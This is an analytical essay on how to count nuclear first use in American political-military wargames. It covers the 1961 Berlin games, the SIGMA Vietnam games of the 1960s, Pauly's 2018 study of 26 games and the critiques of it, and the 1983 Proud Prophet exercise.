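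Red and Blue began each session by reviewing their aims and choices in a given situation, then wrote their strategies at the same time. Each strategy covered the team's immediate moves, later moves, and responses to the adversary's likely actions. Control combined the two strategies and projected them to a future date, adding outside events and the actions of other countries. It gave each side a separate version of the resulting situation, because their intelligence differed, and the next session started from there.

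After four sessions, the teams exchanged all their papers. Red, Blue and Control then assessed the likely outcome separately, and everyone met for a final discussion. A reader could therefore find evidence of Blue's decision in several places, which helps when a page is missing.

The game easily meets the two conditions for inclusion. The organisers planned to start when a military step was imminent or already under way, because they thought the format suited military moves better than pure diplomacy. The teams could also look beyond Berlin, and according to the paper, strategic forces might become their main concern. The game had no scripted ending. Control would speed up play, but mainly to fit the exercise into a weekend.

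Both teams in the Berlin game were to find the best strategy consistent with their side's objectives, and Red, unlike the Red team in POLEX II, was not to imitate the Soviet government. A nuclear strike by Red would so have been evidence of what an American thought would benefit Moscow, and much weaker evidence of what Moscow would do.

The organisers doubted that such a game could predict outcomes or test policies, and thought a single experience "could not prove much". They wanted players to agree not to take the course of events too seriously, so that they would feel free to experiment. That could have made the players bolder than they would have been in office, which is another reason to treat this game as one observation among many.

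### What happened when force was available

The fullest description of play comes from a veteran of these early-1960s games, in an interview held by WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster. He had expected it to be easy to design crises that went to the brink of nuclear war. The first game he joined was supposed to study events at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers, because its organisers assumed that a war in Europe would become nuclear very quickly. Over many games, little happened at that headquarters, and the wars rarely came close to nuclear use.

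A typical scenario began with an uprising in East Germany. Soviet forces moved in, and the Western garrisons in Berlin needed rescue or reinforcement. Blue might send troops up the autobahn with orders to clear obstacles, return fire and continue to Berlin. Each side tried to make the other choose between taking the next dangerous step and backing down, hoping it would back down.

Speed often mattered more than size in these confrontations. A platoon could be enough if it arrived within 24 hours, but a team that took longer needed a company, and after 72 hours it needed an even larger force. The players had plenty of ways to use force short of nuclear weapons if they acted early.

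Control fed the teams false information about each other to make them act more aggressively, but this rarely worked. The veteran said this was because senior American officials were too cautious to do in a game what they would have considered reckless in life, and because they expected the same caution from the Soviets. He also thought players had a strong sense that American and Soviet troops must never shoot at each other. Red was more willing to use East German troops than its own to confront the Americans.

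This is valuable evidence of restraint, but much of it concerns decisions made before the players reached the nuclear threshold. If Soviet and American soldiers never fought, the players did not have to decide whether to fire a nuclear weapon to avoid losing a battle. An analyst should therefore record the highest level of violence in each game as well as whether it went nuclear. Ten games that stopped at a roadblock and ten in which Blue lost a conventional war without using nuclear weapons would both give a nuclear-use rate of zero, but the second group would be much stronger evidence of restraint.

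The interview is also a recollection of many games, and "rarely" allows for exceptions. It suggests that nuclear use in the Berlin games of 1961 was unlikely, but the veteran did not say which games he had in mind. To code either weekend, an analyst needs the teams' strategies and Control's projections.

### Working through a coding decision

The Berlin design makes first use hard to code, because the teams were supposed to write conditional orders. In an invented example, Blue's strategy in the second session is to send a battalion up the autobahn and, if Soviet forces destroy it, to fire one nuclear weapon at a Soviet airfield in East Germany. A coder would have to decide whether writing that order counts as a first use.

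Blue has not yet used nuclear weapons, because its planned strike depends on an action Red may never take. If Control rules that the battalion gets through, nobody fires and the game remains one of non-use. The analyst should still note the order, because a team that wrote it was closer to nuclear use than a team that ruled out a strike.

Suppose Control rules that Red destroyed the battalion, and Control's next projection includes the explosion at the airfield. This counts as a first use by Blue even though Blue did not meet again to approve the strike, because its earlier order left nothing more to decide. Control only determined that the condition had occurred. The use was tactical because the target was an airfield close to the fighting.

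If Blue's order is only to "consider" or prepare for a nuclear strike, Blue has not decided to launch one, and Control cannot make that decision for Blue. If Control inserts a nuclear explosion anyway, the analyst should record Control as the source and leave the game out of the count of team decisions. The same applies if Control has a third country use a nuclear weapon.

Another of the veteran's games gives a good reason not to count every conditional plan as a use of force. American, British, French and German players were testing an agreement that set out in advance what to do at each of three stages of a crisis. After two and a half days, they agreed that its main effect had been to make them debate which stage they were in instead of what to do next, with the same arguments. The plan looked automatic on paper, but people still had to decide whether its conditions had been met.

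Conditional orders in the final session are harder to code. The Berlin design had no fifth projection, so the game could end before an order to fire nuclear weapons if Red attacked was tested. All three teams would then give their views on what would probably have happened. A view that the war would have gone nuclear is an estimate, so the game should still be coded as non-use, with a note that play ended first. An outright order to fire in the last session counts as first use even if Control never worked out the damage, because the code depends on the decision.

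Applying the same rule to other entries gives these codes:

| Entry in the file | First use? | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| A player proposes a strike and the team rejects it | No | Who proposed it, and the objections |
| A team threatens a strike in a diplomatic message | No | The threat and its target |
| A team moves warheads or puts bombers on alert | No | The level of readiness |
| A team orders a strike on a condition that never occurs | No | The condition |
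| A team orders a strike on a condition, and Control carries it out | Yes | The wording of both the order and the update |
| A team orders an immediate strike on an adversary without nuclear weapons | Yes | The target, and whether the use was tactical or strategic |
| Control introduces a nuclear explosion that no team ordered | No | Control's reason, if given |
| A player recommends a strike during the critique | No | The argument |

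The umpires in POLEX II held conditional plans back until the end of a period, whereas the Berlin design made projecting them a routine part of every session. The same sentence could therefore be treated differently in the two games, so the analyst has to read each game's rules before coding its messages.

### The SIGMA games

The SIGMA series consisted of ten games, according to Jacob Ganz, who wrote his master's thesis on them and introduced them at *To War or Not to War* (2024), a public event at the Hoover Institution. The table covers the seven that the catalogues and folder lists identify individually. The numbering implies at least one more, SIGMA I-65.

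Hoover's descriptions give no nuclear outcome for any of these games, so the last column shows where to look for one.

| Game | Date | Players | Moves | Scenario | Where to look for a nuclear decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA I-62 | 1962 | Teams included Blue and Red | Uncertain | Laos, with the conflict spreading to Vietnam | The game's own report; the Hoover item with this title is described as the Berlin game |
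| SIGMA I-64 | 6–9 April 1964 | Three teams of about 15 | Two in the summary, three or more in the tag | Escalation in Vietnam, with a separate team for China | Messages in the 201-page final report |
| SIGMA II-64 | September 1964 | Blue and Red | Three or more, from the tag alone | Vietnam, with no separate team for China | The 199-page final report |
| SIGMA II-65 | 26–30 July 1965 | Lieutenant colonels to major generals, and civilian counterparts | Three | War in Southeast Asia | Game documentation in the final report |
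| SIGMA I-66 | September 1966 | Teams included Blue | Three or more, from the tag alone | Ways to de-escalate the war | The 286 pages of game documentation |
| SIGMA I-67 and II-67 | November 1967 | More than 100 across both games | Not given | The war in Vietnam | Messages and final report among the unarranged files |

In the two 1967 games, Red at times contained separate groups for China, North Vietnam, the Viet Cong and the Soviet Union, and a nuclear strike on any of them would count as first use. The games ran at the same time and were less independent than games about unrelated crises would be, so non-use in both should carry less weight.

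The case for including SIGMA I-66 is weaker than for the 1964 games, because its scenario was about winding down the war and may have given players little reason to think about nuclear weapons. But the United States was fighting a large war at the time, and JASON's scientists examined tactical nuclear use in Vietnam the following year. Deciding whether to include the game requires checking the opening scenario and Control's updates.

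### The two games of 1964

SIGMA I-64 and SIGMA II-64 were played in April and September 1964, while President Johnson and his advisers were deciding how far to enter the Vietnam War. In SIGMA I-64, Blue represented the United States and South Vietnam, Red represented North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and Yellow represented China. SIGMA II-64 had no Yellow team. Hoover's archive also holds the *SIGMA II-64 Memorandum from W.Y. Smith to Bundy*.

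Blue was the only team in the April game that could have used nuclear weapons first, unless the scenario gave China a bomb early. China did not test its first nuclear device until October 1964, and North Vietnam had none. No team represented Moscow, so any Soviet nuclear response would presumably have had to come from Control.

Blue could therefore use nuclear weapons against either opponent without expecting nuclear retaliation from it, though Blue's players might still have feared a Soviet response. This makes the SIGMA games a useful comparison with the Berlin games, where Red had nuclear weapons. If players held back in both settings, fear of immediate retaliation by the opposing team would be a weaker explanation for their restraint. But Blue also had less at stake in Vietnam than in a war with the Soviet Union, which could explain non-use just as well.

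The target also needs recording, because a strike on North Vietnamese troops or supply routes would be an attempt to win the local war, while a strike on China would extend the war to a much larger country. If Blue discussed nuclear weapons only as a response to China sending its army south, the plan would depend on Yellow's next move in the April game and on Red's or Control's in the September game. Under the rule from the Berlin example, it would count as first use only if China intervened and Blue's order took effect.

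*The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports neither a nuclear strike nor a debate about one. It finds that the United States could not control how the conflict escalated, but that could mean more troops, more bombing or a wider war. The article makes nuclear use in these two games less likely, since an account of escalation would probably have mentioned a strike, but it is not enough to record them as games without nuclear use. An article about bombing and political judgement could also have left out a nuclear proposal that Blue debated and rejected, and that debate would be the most useful part of the file for a study of restraint.

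A sensible first step is to search for the word "nuclear" in the 201 pages for April and the 199 pages of the Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma II-64 final report*. But officials might have written "special weapons", or a scanner might have misread the word, so the analyst also needs to read each of Blue's orders and Control's following update in full. Until someone has done that, the outcome should stay blank, even though non-use is a good guess because Pauly found nuclear use in only two of 26 games overall.

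### The forecast about bombing

The SIGMA games are famous for a different result, the failure of bombing. Schneider and Ganz report that in every game Blue tried to bomb North Vietnam into giving up, and that this did not work. The director of a 1964 game judged that the North could probably absorb "any quantity of punishment" that South Vietnam could then deliver by air and commando raids, and still keep up its pressure on the South. Players in the 1962 game had already concluded that American troops, once sent, would stay for some time.

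Details of the games were also close to what happened. Ganz told the Hoover audience that in the games, a major bombing campaign began in early spring 1965 and Marines landed at Da Nang on 26 February. The real campaign began on 2 March and the Marines arrived on 8 March. The games included more than 500,000 American troops and large protests at home. In 1964 George Ball, the under secretary of state, used a recent game to argue against bombing the North. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, to Johnson.

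That record is impressive, but it mostly shows how well Control and Red understood the war. Control had to judge how much damage bombing did and how long North Vietnam could endure it, while nuclear restraint depended on what Blue chose to do once its strategy had failed. Control could have been right about the bombing even if Blue's players were far more cautious or reckless than a real government. The United States did fight the war without nuclear weapons, but a single war is weak confirmation, especially since non-use would have been the safe prediction for almost any conflict since 1945.

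The forecast helps show how much pressure Blue was under. Its bombing had failed and its war was expanding towards half a million troops, so it had more reason to consider nuclear weapons than a winning team would. Some players thought Control had been unfair. LeMay, Bundy and McNamara all attacked the games as biased, and one complaint was that they gave too little weight to airpower. If that complaint was right, Blue faced a harder war than it should have, and a decision not to use nuclear weapons would be stronger evidence of restraint. But Blue could still send more troops or negotiate, so failure in the air did not force it to choose between nuclear weapons and defeat.

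## Counting first use in 26 games, 1958–1972

Pauly's 2018 study of nuclear restraint supplies the missing outcome of SIGMA I-64. The players did not use nuclear weapons, and the only reason he recorded was that they saw no practical need for them. The study, published in *International Security*, covers 26 American political-military games played between 1958 and 1972. Players used nuclear weapons in two of the 26, both times against a nuclear-armed adversary.

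First use in two of 26 games is a rate of about 7.7 per cent, the natural starting point for a base rate. Most of the article is about why players held back, and most of the criticism of it concerns those reasons. Some of that criticism does not affect the count of uses.

### Where the games came from

Pauly studied why no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Evidence is scarce because states keep most records of nuclear decision-making secret. *Article Review 120*, Ludvik's 2019 review of Pauly's article, mentions two earlier approaches. Nina Tannenwald reconstructed historical cases for *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), where she argues that a shared sense of prohibition has helped to restrain American leaders. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino ran survey experiments on the public in 2013, but the public doesn't make these decisions.

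Games offered a third source, since experienced officials and officers had played them and the organisers had recorded long discussions afterwards in which players explained their choices. According to Pauly's online appendix, reviewers who declassify these files withhold details such as weapon capabilities more often than they withhold what the players decided and said. The TAU I-67 file may be an exception, because the Johnson Library has closed almost all of it.

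Pauly used declassified records and records that had never been secret. The earliest of the 26 games is POLEX I, which MIT ran in 1958 about a crisis in Poland. The set includes games against opponents with and without nuclear weapons. Because it covers only 1958 to 1972, it excludes both of RAND's Cold War Games, as well as Able Archer and the other exercises of 1983.

The 26 games can't be treated as a random sample. If the Pentagon held three or four games a year from 1961 to 1972, the rate it reported in 1965, it would have held 36 to 48. MIT's twelve bring the total to 48 to 60, so Pauly's set would be roughly half of the games that officials and strategists played. This estimate is crude because the Pentagon's pace may have changed, but it suggests the count may be missing the outcomes of many games.

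Pauly later co-wrote a guide to this kind of research, *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022), which explains how political scientists can run new games or use archival ones, and how to deal with bias and generalisation. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, reports that the guide warns of bias in archival work from the design of the games, the way organisers collected the data, and declassification. All three sources of bias apply to the 26 games.

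The broad category of strategic elites includes a national security adviser, a lieutenant colonel on a planning staff and many of the academics who played at MIT. Pauly argues that the games validly simulated how leaders and their advisers would debate nuclear use in a crisis. This claim is fairly modest, and easier to defend than a claim that any particular player would have decided as a president would.

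Ludvik's best anecdote on realism is about John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played in games that Schelling designed at Walt Rostow's request a few months before the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, McNaughton remarked that it "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". Ludvik adds that some players, such as McGeorge Bundy, also advised presidents in real crises where nuclear use was possible. McNaughton's remark is good evidence that the games felt like a crisis to those taking part, but it doesn't show whether he would have given the same advice in both.

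Tecott, who was teaching at the US Naval War College, is more doubtful. She accepts that games are more lifelike than surveys, but thinks it is still a leap to conclude that players behave as policymakers would when real cities and millions of lives are at stake. That is a serious objection to using the rate of 2 in 26 to forecast what governments will do. It matters less when the rate is compared with results from other games, because players in all these games know, or could know, that nobody will die.

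### The two games with nuclear use

Coding use is simpler than coding reasons, because an analyst only has to establish that someone in the game detonated a nuclear weapon. Counting nuclear use instead of first use also makes little difference here. Someone has to fire first in any nuclear exchange, so two games with use should mean two games with first use, whichever side fired. The exceptions would be a game in which Control introduced the explosion without an order from a team, or one that opened with a nuclear war already under way.

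Ludvik doesn't name the two games, and the article's official summary mentions only the players who decided against an attack. Pauly's appendix, in the Dataverse repository under the code CXXSTK, contains his information on scenarios and coding. An analyst should check the appendix and the game files for which team fired first, what it fired at, and what it hoped to gain. Without the target, the analyst can't classify either case as tactical or strategic use.

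POLEX I, SIGMA I-64, EPSILON 72 and DETEX, an MIT game on naval weapons, are certainly not among the two, because all four ended without nuclear use. The most likely candidates are games about a confrontation with the Soviet Union. The Pentagon ran two games on Soviet and American strategic weapons, BETA I-67 and II-67, side by side between 20 April and 16 May 1967, with an emphasis on ballistic missile defence. The Hoover Institution's *SIGMA II-67 and BETA I Game Report* gives no nuclear outcome for either BETA game, so their subject is the only reason to check them.

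Some of the adversaries in Pauly's 26 games had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and others did not. Both cases of first use were against nuclear-armed adversaries, so the rate in those games is higher than the overall 2 in 26, and the rate in the other games is zero.

Fear of retaliation alone does not easily explain this pattern. If it were the only restraint, players should have used nuclear weapons against opponents that had none, but the only two teams that used them did so against opponents that also had them. The likely explanation is that crises with a nuclear power had higher stakes, which gave players more reason to consider extreme measures as well as more reason to fear them. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of the stakes from that of the risk of retaliation.

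### The reasons players gave

Pauly took five explanations for nuclear non-use from the existing literature and searched the records for players voicing them, for example by talking about deterrence or practicality. He adapted the method from Tannenwald, who had looked for what she called "taboo talk" among real officials. Pauly treated the explanations as compatible, so one game could count towards several. The table gives the results as Ludvik reports them.

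| Reason | What players argued | Games in which it appears | Games in which it appears alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The adversary might retaliate | 12 | 5 |
| Practicality | The weapons were unnecessary, or conventional ones would work better | 9 | 1 (SIGMA I-64) |
| Reputation | Using them would damage a reputation worth protecting | 8 | 0 |
| Ethics | Using them would be wrong | 3 | 0 |
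| Precedent | Using them would make later use by others more likely | 1 | 0 |

Ludvik gives two conflicting counts for ethics. He reports three games when he cites the pages of Pauly's tables, but near the end of his review he mentions only two references, even though three games with ethical talk would contain at least three. Three games is the better figure because it comes with the page citation, and ethics ranks fourth either way.

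The five counts add up to 33 mentions, but they don't cover all 26 games. In six games, the players gave only one reason. The other 27 mentions come from games with at least two reasons, so there are at most 13 of those games. There are also at least eight, because reputation appears in eight games and never alone. Between 14 and 19 games therefore have a recorded reason, and between seven and 12 have none.

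Deterrence appears as a reason in fewer than half of all the games, but in between 63 and 86 per cent of those whose players gave a reason that Pauly could classify. The games with no classified reason could include the two with nuclear use, games whose records were too ambiguous to code, and games in which nobody raised the subject. The last kind would be the least informative about restraint, because their players never considered nuclear use and so never decided against it.

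Ludvik's main theoretical objection is that the counts may not prove the five reasons are separate causes. If they are, each should be able to prevent nuclear use on its own. The best evidence would be games in which players gave only one reason and did not use nuclear weapons. Deterrence was the only reason given in five such games, and practicality in one. Reputation, ethics and precedent never appear alone, so they may work only in combination.

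He is right that the evidence is thinner for those three, but the test is weaker than it looks even for deterrence. A transcript includes only the reasons that players said aloud and someone wrote down, so a reason that appears alone may not have been the only one. A team might have cited the danger of retaliation because it settled the argument, and never raised its other objections. Players can also use the discussion after a game to justify a choice they made on instinct.

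In two of the games, a team used nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed adversary, so the risk of retaliation was not always enough to prevent an attack. The players either thought retaliation unlikely or expected it and attacked anyway. Knowing which would help explain why restraint failed.

### Disputed codings

Ludvik thinks that roughly a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions are debatable, though he does not say they are wrong. He objects that the article's definitions are too brief to show why a given passage counts as one reason and not another, and he gives two examples from the appendix.

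Participants in EPSILON 72 reported that none of them, military or civilian, saw any real role for nuclear weapons in the limited fighting they faced. They also doubted that political leaders would use the weapons even in a larger war. Nobody would assure them that the conflict would not escalate after a nuclear strike, or that an escalated war would achieve a worthwhile political objective. The speaker said they had "waltzed around this question."

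Pauly coded the passage as deterrence because the players were worried about escalation. Ludvik would have added practicality because they saw no military need for the weapons. Practicality is arguably the better code for explaining why this game ended without nuclear use. The players judged that nuclear weapons had no role in the game in front of them, whereas their worry about escalation was mostly about a larger war that had not happened.

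The other example is DETEX. Bloomfield (1965) reported on it and a companion exercise, EXDET, which examined naval weapons systems in crises. The organisers had set up the game to make small tactical nuclear weapons as attractive and as safe to use as possible. Even so, the players acting as American policymakers never saw how nuclear bombing could effectively deter further attack.

Pauly marked the passage as ambiguous. Ludvik suggests classifying it as practicality, and the wording supports him. "Deter" refers here to the purpose of the bombing, not to the players' fear of being bombed in return, and they rejected the bombing because they did not think it would work. Pauly may have hesitated because he defined practicality as a lack of tactical necessity, and discouraging another attack is more than a tactical aim. If so, the problem is with the definition, and this supports Ludvik's request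 for a fuller one.

If we accept both of Ludvik's suggestions, practicality could rise from nine games to 11, one fewer than deterrence. The increase would be smaller if either game already counted towards practicality because of another passage. Deterrence, practicality and reputation are within four games of each other, so reclassifying a handful of passages could change their order. Precedent, with one game, could catch up only if coders had wrongly left it out in almost all the doubtful cases.

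None of this affects the count of uses, which would still be two even if Ludvik were right about every debatable passage. Pauly and Ludvik agree that the players held back in both EPSILON 72 and DETEX, but disagree about why.

### Scenarios in which restraint proves little

Ludvik's complaint about the scenarios is more damaging to a base rate. The article does not describe them, and the appendix gives most of them only a few words. POLEX I is listed only as the "Poland crisis", so a reader can't tell whether the players faced a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact or a Soviet intervention that the West could only watch. NATO's forces stayed on their side of the border when Soviet troops put down the Hungarian rising of 1956 and occupied Czechoslovakia in 1968, so it is no surprise that they did not use nuclear weapons.

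By Bloomfield's account, the teams in POLEX I mostly negotiated, so it is unsurprising that they did not use nuclear weapons. That alone is not a reason to remove the game, because its players may have avoided a war through their own caution. The game belongs in the count if a coup in Poland in 1958 created a serious risk of war between the superpowers. It arguably did, so POLEX I counts as weak evidence of restraint.

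DETEX is much stronger evidence than POLEX I because its organisers had tilted the scenario towards nuclear use and its players still refused. Michaels warned about this kind of stretched scenario, but here it did not produce nuclear use. Both games count equally in the total of games without nuclear use, so readers need more than that total or a few words of description to know that DETEX was a far harder test.

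Ludvik's objection affects the number of games counted, 26, but not the two uses. Excluding one game would barely change the rate, from 7.7 to 8 per cent. If ten of the scenarios had never given players an occasion to consider nuclear weapons, excluding them would raise the rate to 2 in 16, or 12.5 per cent. Finding out how much weak scenarios have lowered the rate would require reading the opening papers of every game.

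The umpires are another source of doubt. Tecott points out that the people who judge outcomes often work in a hurry, out of the players' sight and with goals of their own, and that they sometimes steer a game without admitting it. Control's thirty-day jump in POLEX II was an unusually open example. MIT Political Science's *Reviving war-game scholarship at MIT* quotes a more confident view from Benjamin Harris, a convener of the university's wargaming group, who says that "the game goes where the participants take it".

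Organisers had different incentives depending on whether they wanted to teach or to learn. Tecott gives the example of a designer who hopes players will leave with a healthier concern that conventional fighting could turn nuclear. Such a designer might steer the game towards the nuclear threshold to make the danger vivid, which would raise the rate of nuclear use, or fill the scenario with warnings about escalation, which would lower it. Because the direction of the bias could vary between games, an analyst should note each game's stated purpose next to its outcome.

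### What players thought the president expected

In addition to the five reasons, Pauly says that players conformed to what they thought the president expected. The passage from EPSILON 72 shows how this could work. Its players doubted that political leaders would be willing to use nuclear weapons even in a bigger war, and a team that believes this has little incentive to recommend a strike. An official who personally favoured one might keep quiet because the proposal seemed certain to fail.

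Unlike the other explanations, conformity attributes a player's choice to what the player thought the president wanted. It doesn't explain why players expected the president to be reluctant. The president might have feared retaliation, worried about America's standing, or thought nuclear use immoral. A player who deferred to the president could therefore have been following a moral rule without stating it.

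If many teams held back because they shared a belief about the White House, their decisions were also less independent than 26 separate judgements, which makes the games weaker evidence. Four presidents held office between 1958 and 1972, but the belief could have lasted from one to the next, because officials who moved between the government and the games would have carried their assumptions with them. The count of two would still be correct, but the rate would be a less reliable guide to what players would do under a president they thought willing to use nuclear weapons.

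The records might allow a partial test of whether conformity explains the restraint. Blue's players in POLEX II did not have to imitate the administration, so a president's expectations should have influenced them less than serving officials who were trying to act as their own government would. If players were just as restrained in games with similar instructions, conformity can't be the main explanation.

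### Officials and students

Ludvik considers two of Pauly's findings solid despite the coding problems. One is that strategic elites were much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s. He concludes from this that surveys of the public are a poor guide to what decision-makers would do.

The comparison suggests that the format alone did not produce the low rate of nuclear use. If sitting in a team and writing moves for an umpire were enough to make anyone cautious, the students should have been cautious too. But the games were only similar. The students may have faced different scenarios or umpires, and they had no government careers to protect. A proper test would have given both groups the same crisis under the same Control team.

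This finding is a reason to exclude student games from the base rate. Including them would raise the rate and make it depend on the mix of student and professional games whose files happened to survive. The professional record has a smaller version of this problem because nine students played in MIT's senior games, but they are unlikely to have changed many team decisions.

### Little talk of ethics

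Ludvik also considers the lack of support for a nuclear taboo a solid finding. He argues that if American policymakers had absorbed a moral prohibition on nuclear use, they should have mentioned it clearly and often when they discussed these decisions among themselves. They rarely did, and their objections were mostly about consequences: what the enemy would do, whether the weapons would work, and what other people would think.

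In 2015, Pauly took the players' reluctance as evidence of a moral norm. *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, the Belfer Center's undated announcement of a seminar he gave as a doctoral student, describes a test of how ready experienced players were to cross the nuclear threshold in a range of scenarios and what reasons they gave. By 2018, his reading had changed, and he had found that the players' explanations seldom mentioned morality.

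The two parts of that test can give different answers, which is probably why Pauly's conclusion changed. Rare use fits a moral norm and fear of retaliation equally well. Only the explanations can help to choose between them, and they are the evidence most open to dispute. A reader can accept his count of uses while rejecting either his earlier or his later view of the taboo.

Silence about ethics is also hard to interpret. Officials on a committee may think a moral objection sounds unprofessional, or may see no need for one once a practical argument has persuaded the group. In *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, Emery interprets the restraint of RAND's players as moral intuition that they never put into words. And if the taboo were strong enough, players might not raise the nuclear option at all, which could explain some of the games without a recorded reason.

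That last argument treats both silence and explicit moral talk as evidence of a taboo, so no record could count against one. The excerpts from EPSILON 72 and DETEX are more useful, because the players in both games discussed nuclear weapons. They asked whether the weapons would bring escalation, serve a political objective or prevent another attack. Players who thought the subject forbidden would probably not have discussed it in those terms, although some may have had moral objections that they kept to themselves.

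Players in eight games worried about the reputational damage from nuclear use, part of which would presumably come from other people thinking it wrong. A player could make this argument without personally having any moral objection, but the argument works only if somebody holds a norm against nuclear use. The eight games are therefore consistent with a taboo that American officials saw in others and took into account, whether or not they shared it.

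## Placing Proud Prophet in the record

Pauly's 26 games end in 1972, so they leave out the most famous nuclear game of the Cold War. In Proud Prophet, a secret game that the National Defense University ran in Washington in June 1983, both sides used nuclear weapons, causing half a billion simulated deaths. Anyone calculating a base rate for the whole period has to decide whether to include this game. That decision is harder than the outcome suggests, because the public version of the after-action report lacks the findings, and most of the account of how the game was played comes from two participants and a journalist.

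### How the organisers designed it

More than 200 people took part in Proud Prophet, according to the after-action report. They played on 12 days over seven weeks, with the main phase from 13 to 24 June. The Hoover Institution's archive entry lists the State Department, the CIA, teams from many of the major military commands, and one officer nominated by each service chief. SIGMA I-64 had about 45 players, so Proud Prophet was at least four times as large.

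In War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, Frank Jones (2026), a former Pentagon official who taught at the US Army War College, explains how the game came about. He relies mainly on Paul Bracken's book *The Second Nuclear Age*, a 2022 interview with Phillip Karber, and a New York Times article by William Langewiesche. Bracken, a strategist, was the game's chronicler, and Karber helped to create and run it.

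Karber was a defence analyst whom Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defence secretary, had recruited to head a new Strategic Concepts Development Center at the university. He reported directly to Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The idea for the game came from Schelling, who had wanted to hold a superpower crisis exercise under Kennedy, but McNamara opposed it. Schelling did run games on Berlin in 1961, so the exercise McNamara opposed was presumably larger, with the defence secretary himself taking part.

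In November 1981 Schelling discussed the idea with Weinberger and General David Jones, then the chairman. The aim was to test existing war plans, especially those for defending NATO, under the stress of a crisis, and to have the secretary and the chairman learn from the game in person. Preparation took a year and a half. The organisers wrote scenarios and rules, ran a test simulation, and held a separate game on industrial preparedness and mobilisation. According to Hoover's entry, they also worked issues of interest to Weinberger, supplied by Karber's centre, into the scenario.

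Blue followed MC 14/3, NATO's 1967 doctrine, and a modified but realistic version of the American nuclear war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). Red, a team of Defense Department staff, intelligence analysts and others, used Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. Schelling directed Control.

Weinberger agreed to take part but wanted to keep it secret. He thought the players would behave differently if they knew, and he worried that a leak would reveal the game to the Soviet Union at a tense time. Karber therefore stood in for him, and Ray Sitton, a retired Air Force general, stood in for General John Vessey, who had succeeded Jones as chairman. In this account, Weinberger and Vessey made the final decisions without the other players knowing.

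The evidence for Schelling's role, and for the hidden part that Weinberger and Vessey played, comes from participants' accounts. Hoover's entry confirms that Weinberger took an interest in the design, which fits the story but doesn't prove that he gave orders during play. An official report is unlikely to have named two men who were hiding their involvement, so the omission of their names is not evidence against the story.

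### From a biological attack to general nuclear war

Frank Jones takes the sequence of events from Karber and Langewiesche. Red began with a biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital. NATO needed four days to work out who was responsible. It then expected an invasion and put its forces on the defensive along the whole West German border.

The Warsaw Pact attacked soon afterwards. NATO's line held but was weak in the north, near the Belgian-Dutch border. Red used chemical weapons on NATO air bases so that fewer aircraft could take off to attack its tanks. Neither the biological nor the chemical attack crossed the nuclear threshold.

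When Warsaw Pact forces began to break through, Weinberger ordered a limited use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. Blue was therefore the first side to use nuclear weapons in Proud Prophet. The use was tactical, because artillery shells can reach only forces fairly close to the front.

MC 14/3 provided for such an order. NATO would first try direct defence, fighting at the level the attacker had chosen. If that failed, it would turn to deliberate escalation, which could include limited nuclear strikes. The final stage was a general nuclear response against the enemy's nuclear forces, other military targets and, as required, cities and industry. Blue's shells belonged to the stage of deliberate escalation. The doctrine gave NATO's leaders a reason to fire first if they were losing, but left them to decide whether and when to do so.

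Red replied with its own nuclear weapons, mainly to stop reinforcements from reaching the front, which then stabilised. American planners had assumed that Soviet leaders would accept a ceasefire at about this point, after seeing that NATO was willing to use nuclear weapons. Instead, both sides moved on to longer-range theatre weapons and destroyed ports, bridges and other infrastructure across Western and Central Europe, with especially heavy damage in Poland. They used a hotline to explain their actions to each other, but neither trusted what it heard.

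Both sides then fired strategic weapons at military targets, including the Soviet naval base at Baltiysk and an air base near Kaliningrad, and the strikes also damaged cities. Langewiesche's article, as quoted in *Nuclear War Games*, a critical review at Lawyers, Guns & Money, describes Paris, London, Brussels and every major German and Polish city as already gone. Sweden, Japan, South Korea, the Philippines, Singapore, Hawaii and Alaska had also been attacked. More people had died than in the Second World War, and neither side would consider surrender.

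With Western Europe and Poland in ruins, Weinberger ordered the general nuclear response. The figure most people remember is the death toll of half a billion, which depends on the game staff's assumptions about the weapons' effects as well as on the players' decisions.

Some labels in the accounts of Proud Prophet can mislead. Langewiesche writes that the fighting was still mostly "tactical" when the great cities of Europe had been destroyed, but this count defines attacks on cities as strategic. Frank Jones writes that the European part of the Soviet Union was untouched before the final stage, but that area included Baltiysk and Kaliningrad, as well as Belarus and the Baltic republics, which Langewiesche lists among the places hit. The players may have believed they were sparing the Soviet homeland because they had not yet attacked its centre.

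Langewiesche also reports that the players had become genuinely angry. Emery argued that an absorbing game makes players feel responsible and therefore cautious. In Proud Prophet, involvement seems to have had a different effect, at least once the cities were burning. This does not refute Emery's argument about first use, because the anger Langewiesche describes came after both sides had fired.

The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money finds the escalation unsurprising. It argues that a war that includes nuclear weapons has no natural stopping point, so any plan to mix them into conventional fighting leads to the same outcome as an all-out surprise attack. Proud Prophet supports this, since both sides had an obvious chance to stop when the front stabilised and neither took it.

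The results of later games are more mixed. Frank Jones says that Proud Prophet was no aberration because wargames in 2004 and 2018 ended similarly. Two games chosen for their similar endings can't show how common such endings are. Lawyers, Guns & Money mentions a more useful set, in which the organisers played a war between the United States and China 15 times to find out what would make nuclear use more likely. Three of the 15 games ended in general nuclear war, so the other 12 stopped somewhere short of it.

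In a base rate of first use, Proud Prophet counts because of the artillery shells, regardless of what happened afterward. It would count the same if Red had accepted a ceasefire an hour later and a few hundred soldiers had died.

### How far to trust the story

The Defense Department released the after-action report with heavy deletions. Frank Jones regrets that the released text omits the findings and their "real world implications". In the report, the organisers caution against drawing firm lessons from one course of play. They were right, because each step in the escalation depended on the one before it, and a different reply from Red to the first shells could have changed everything that followed.

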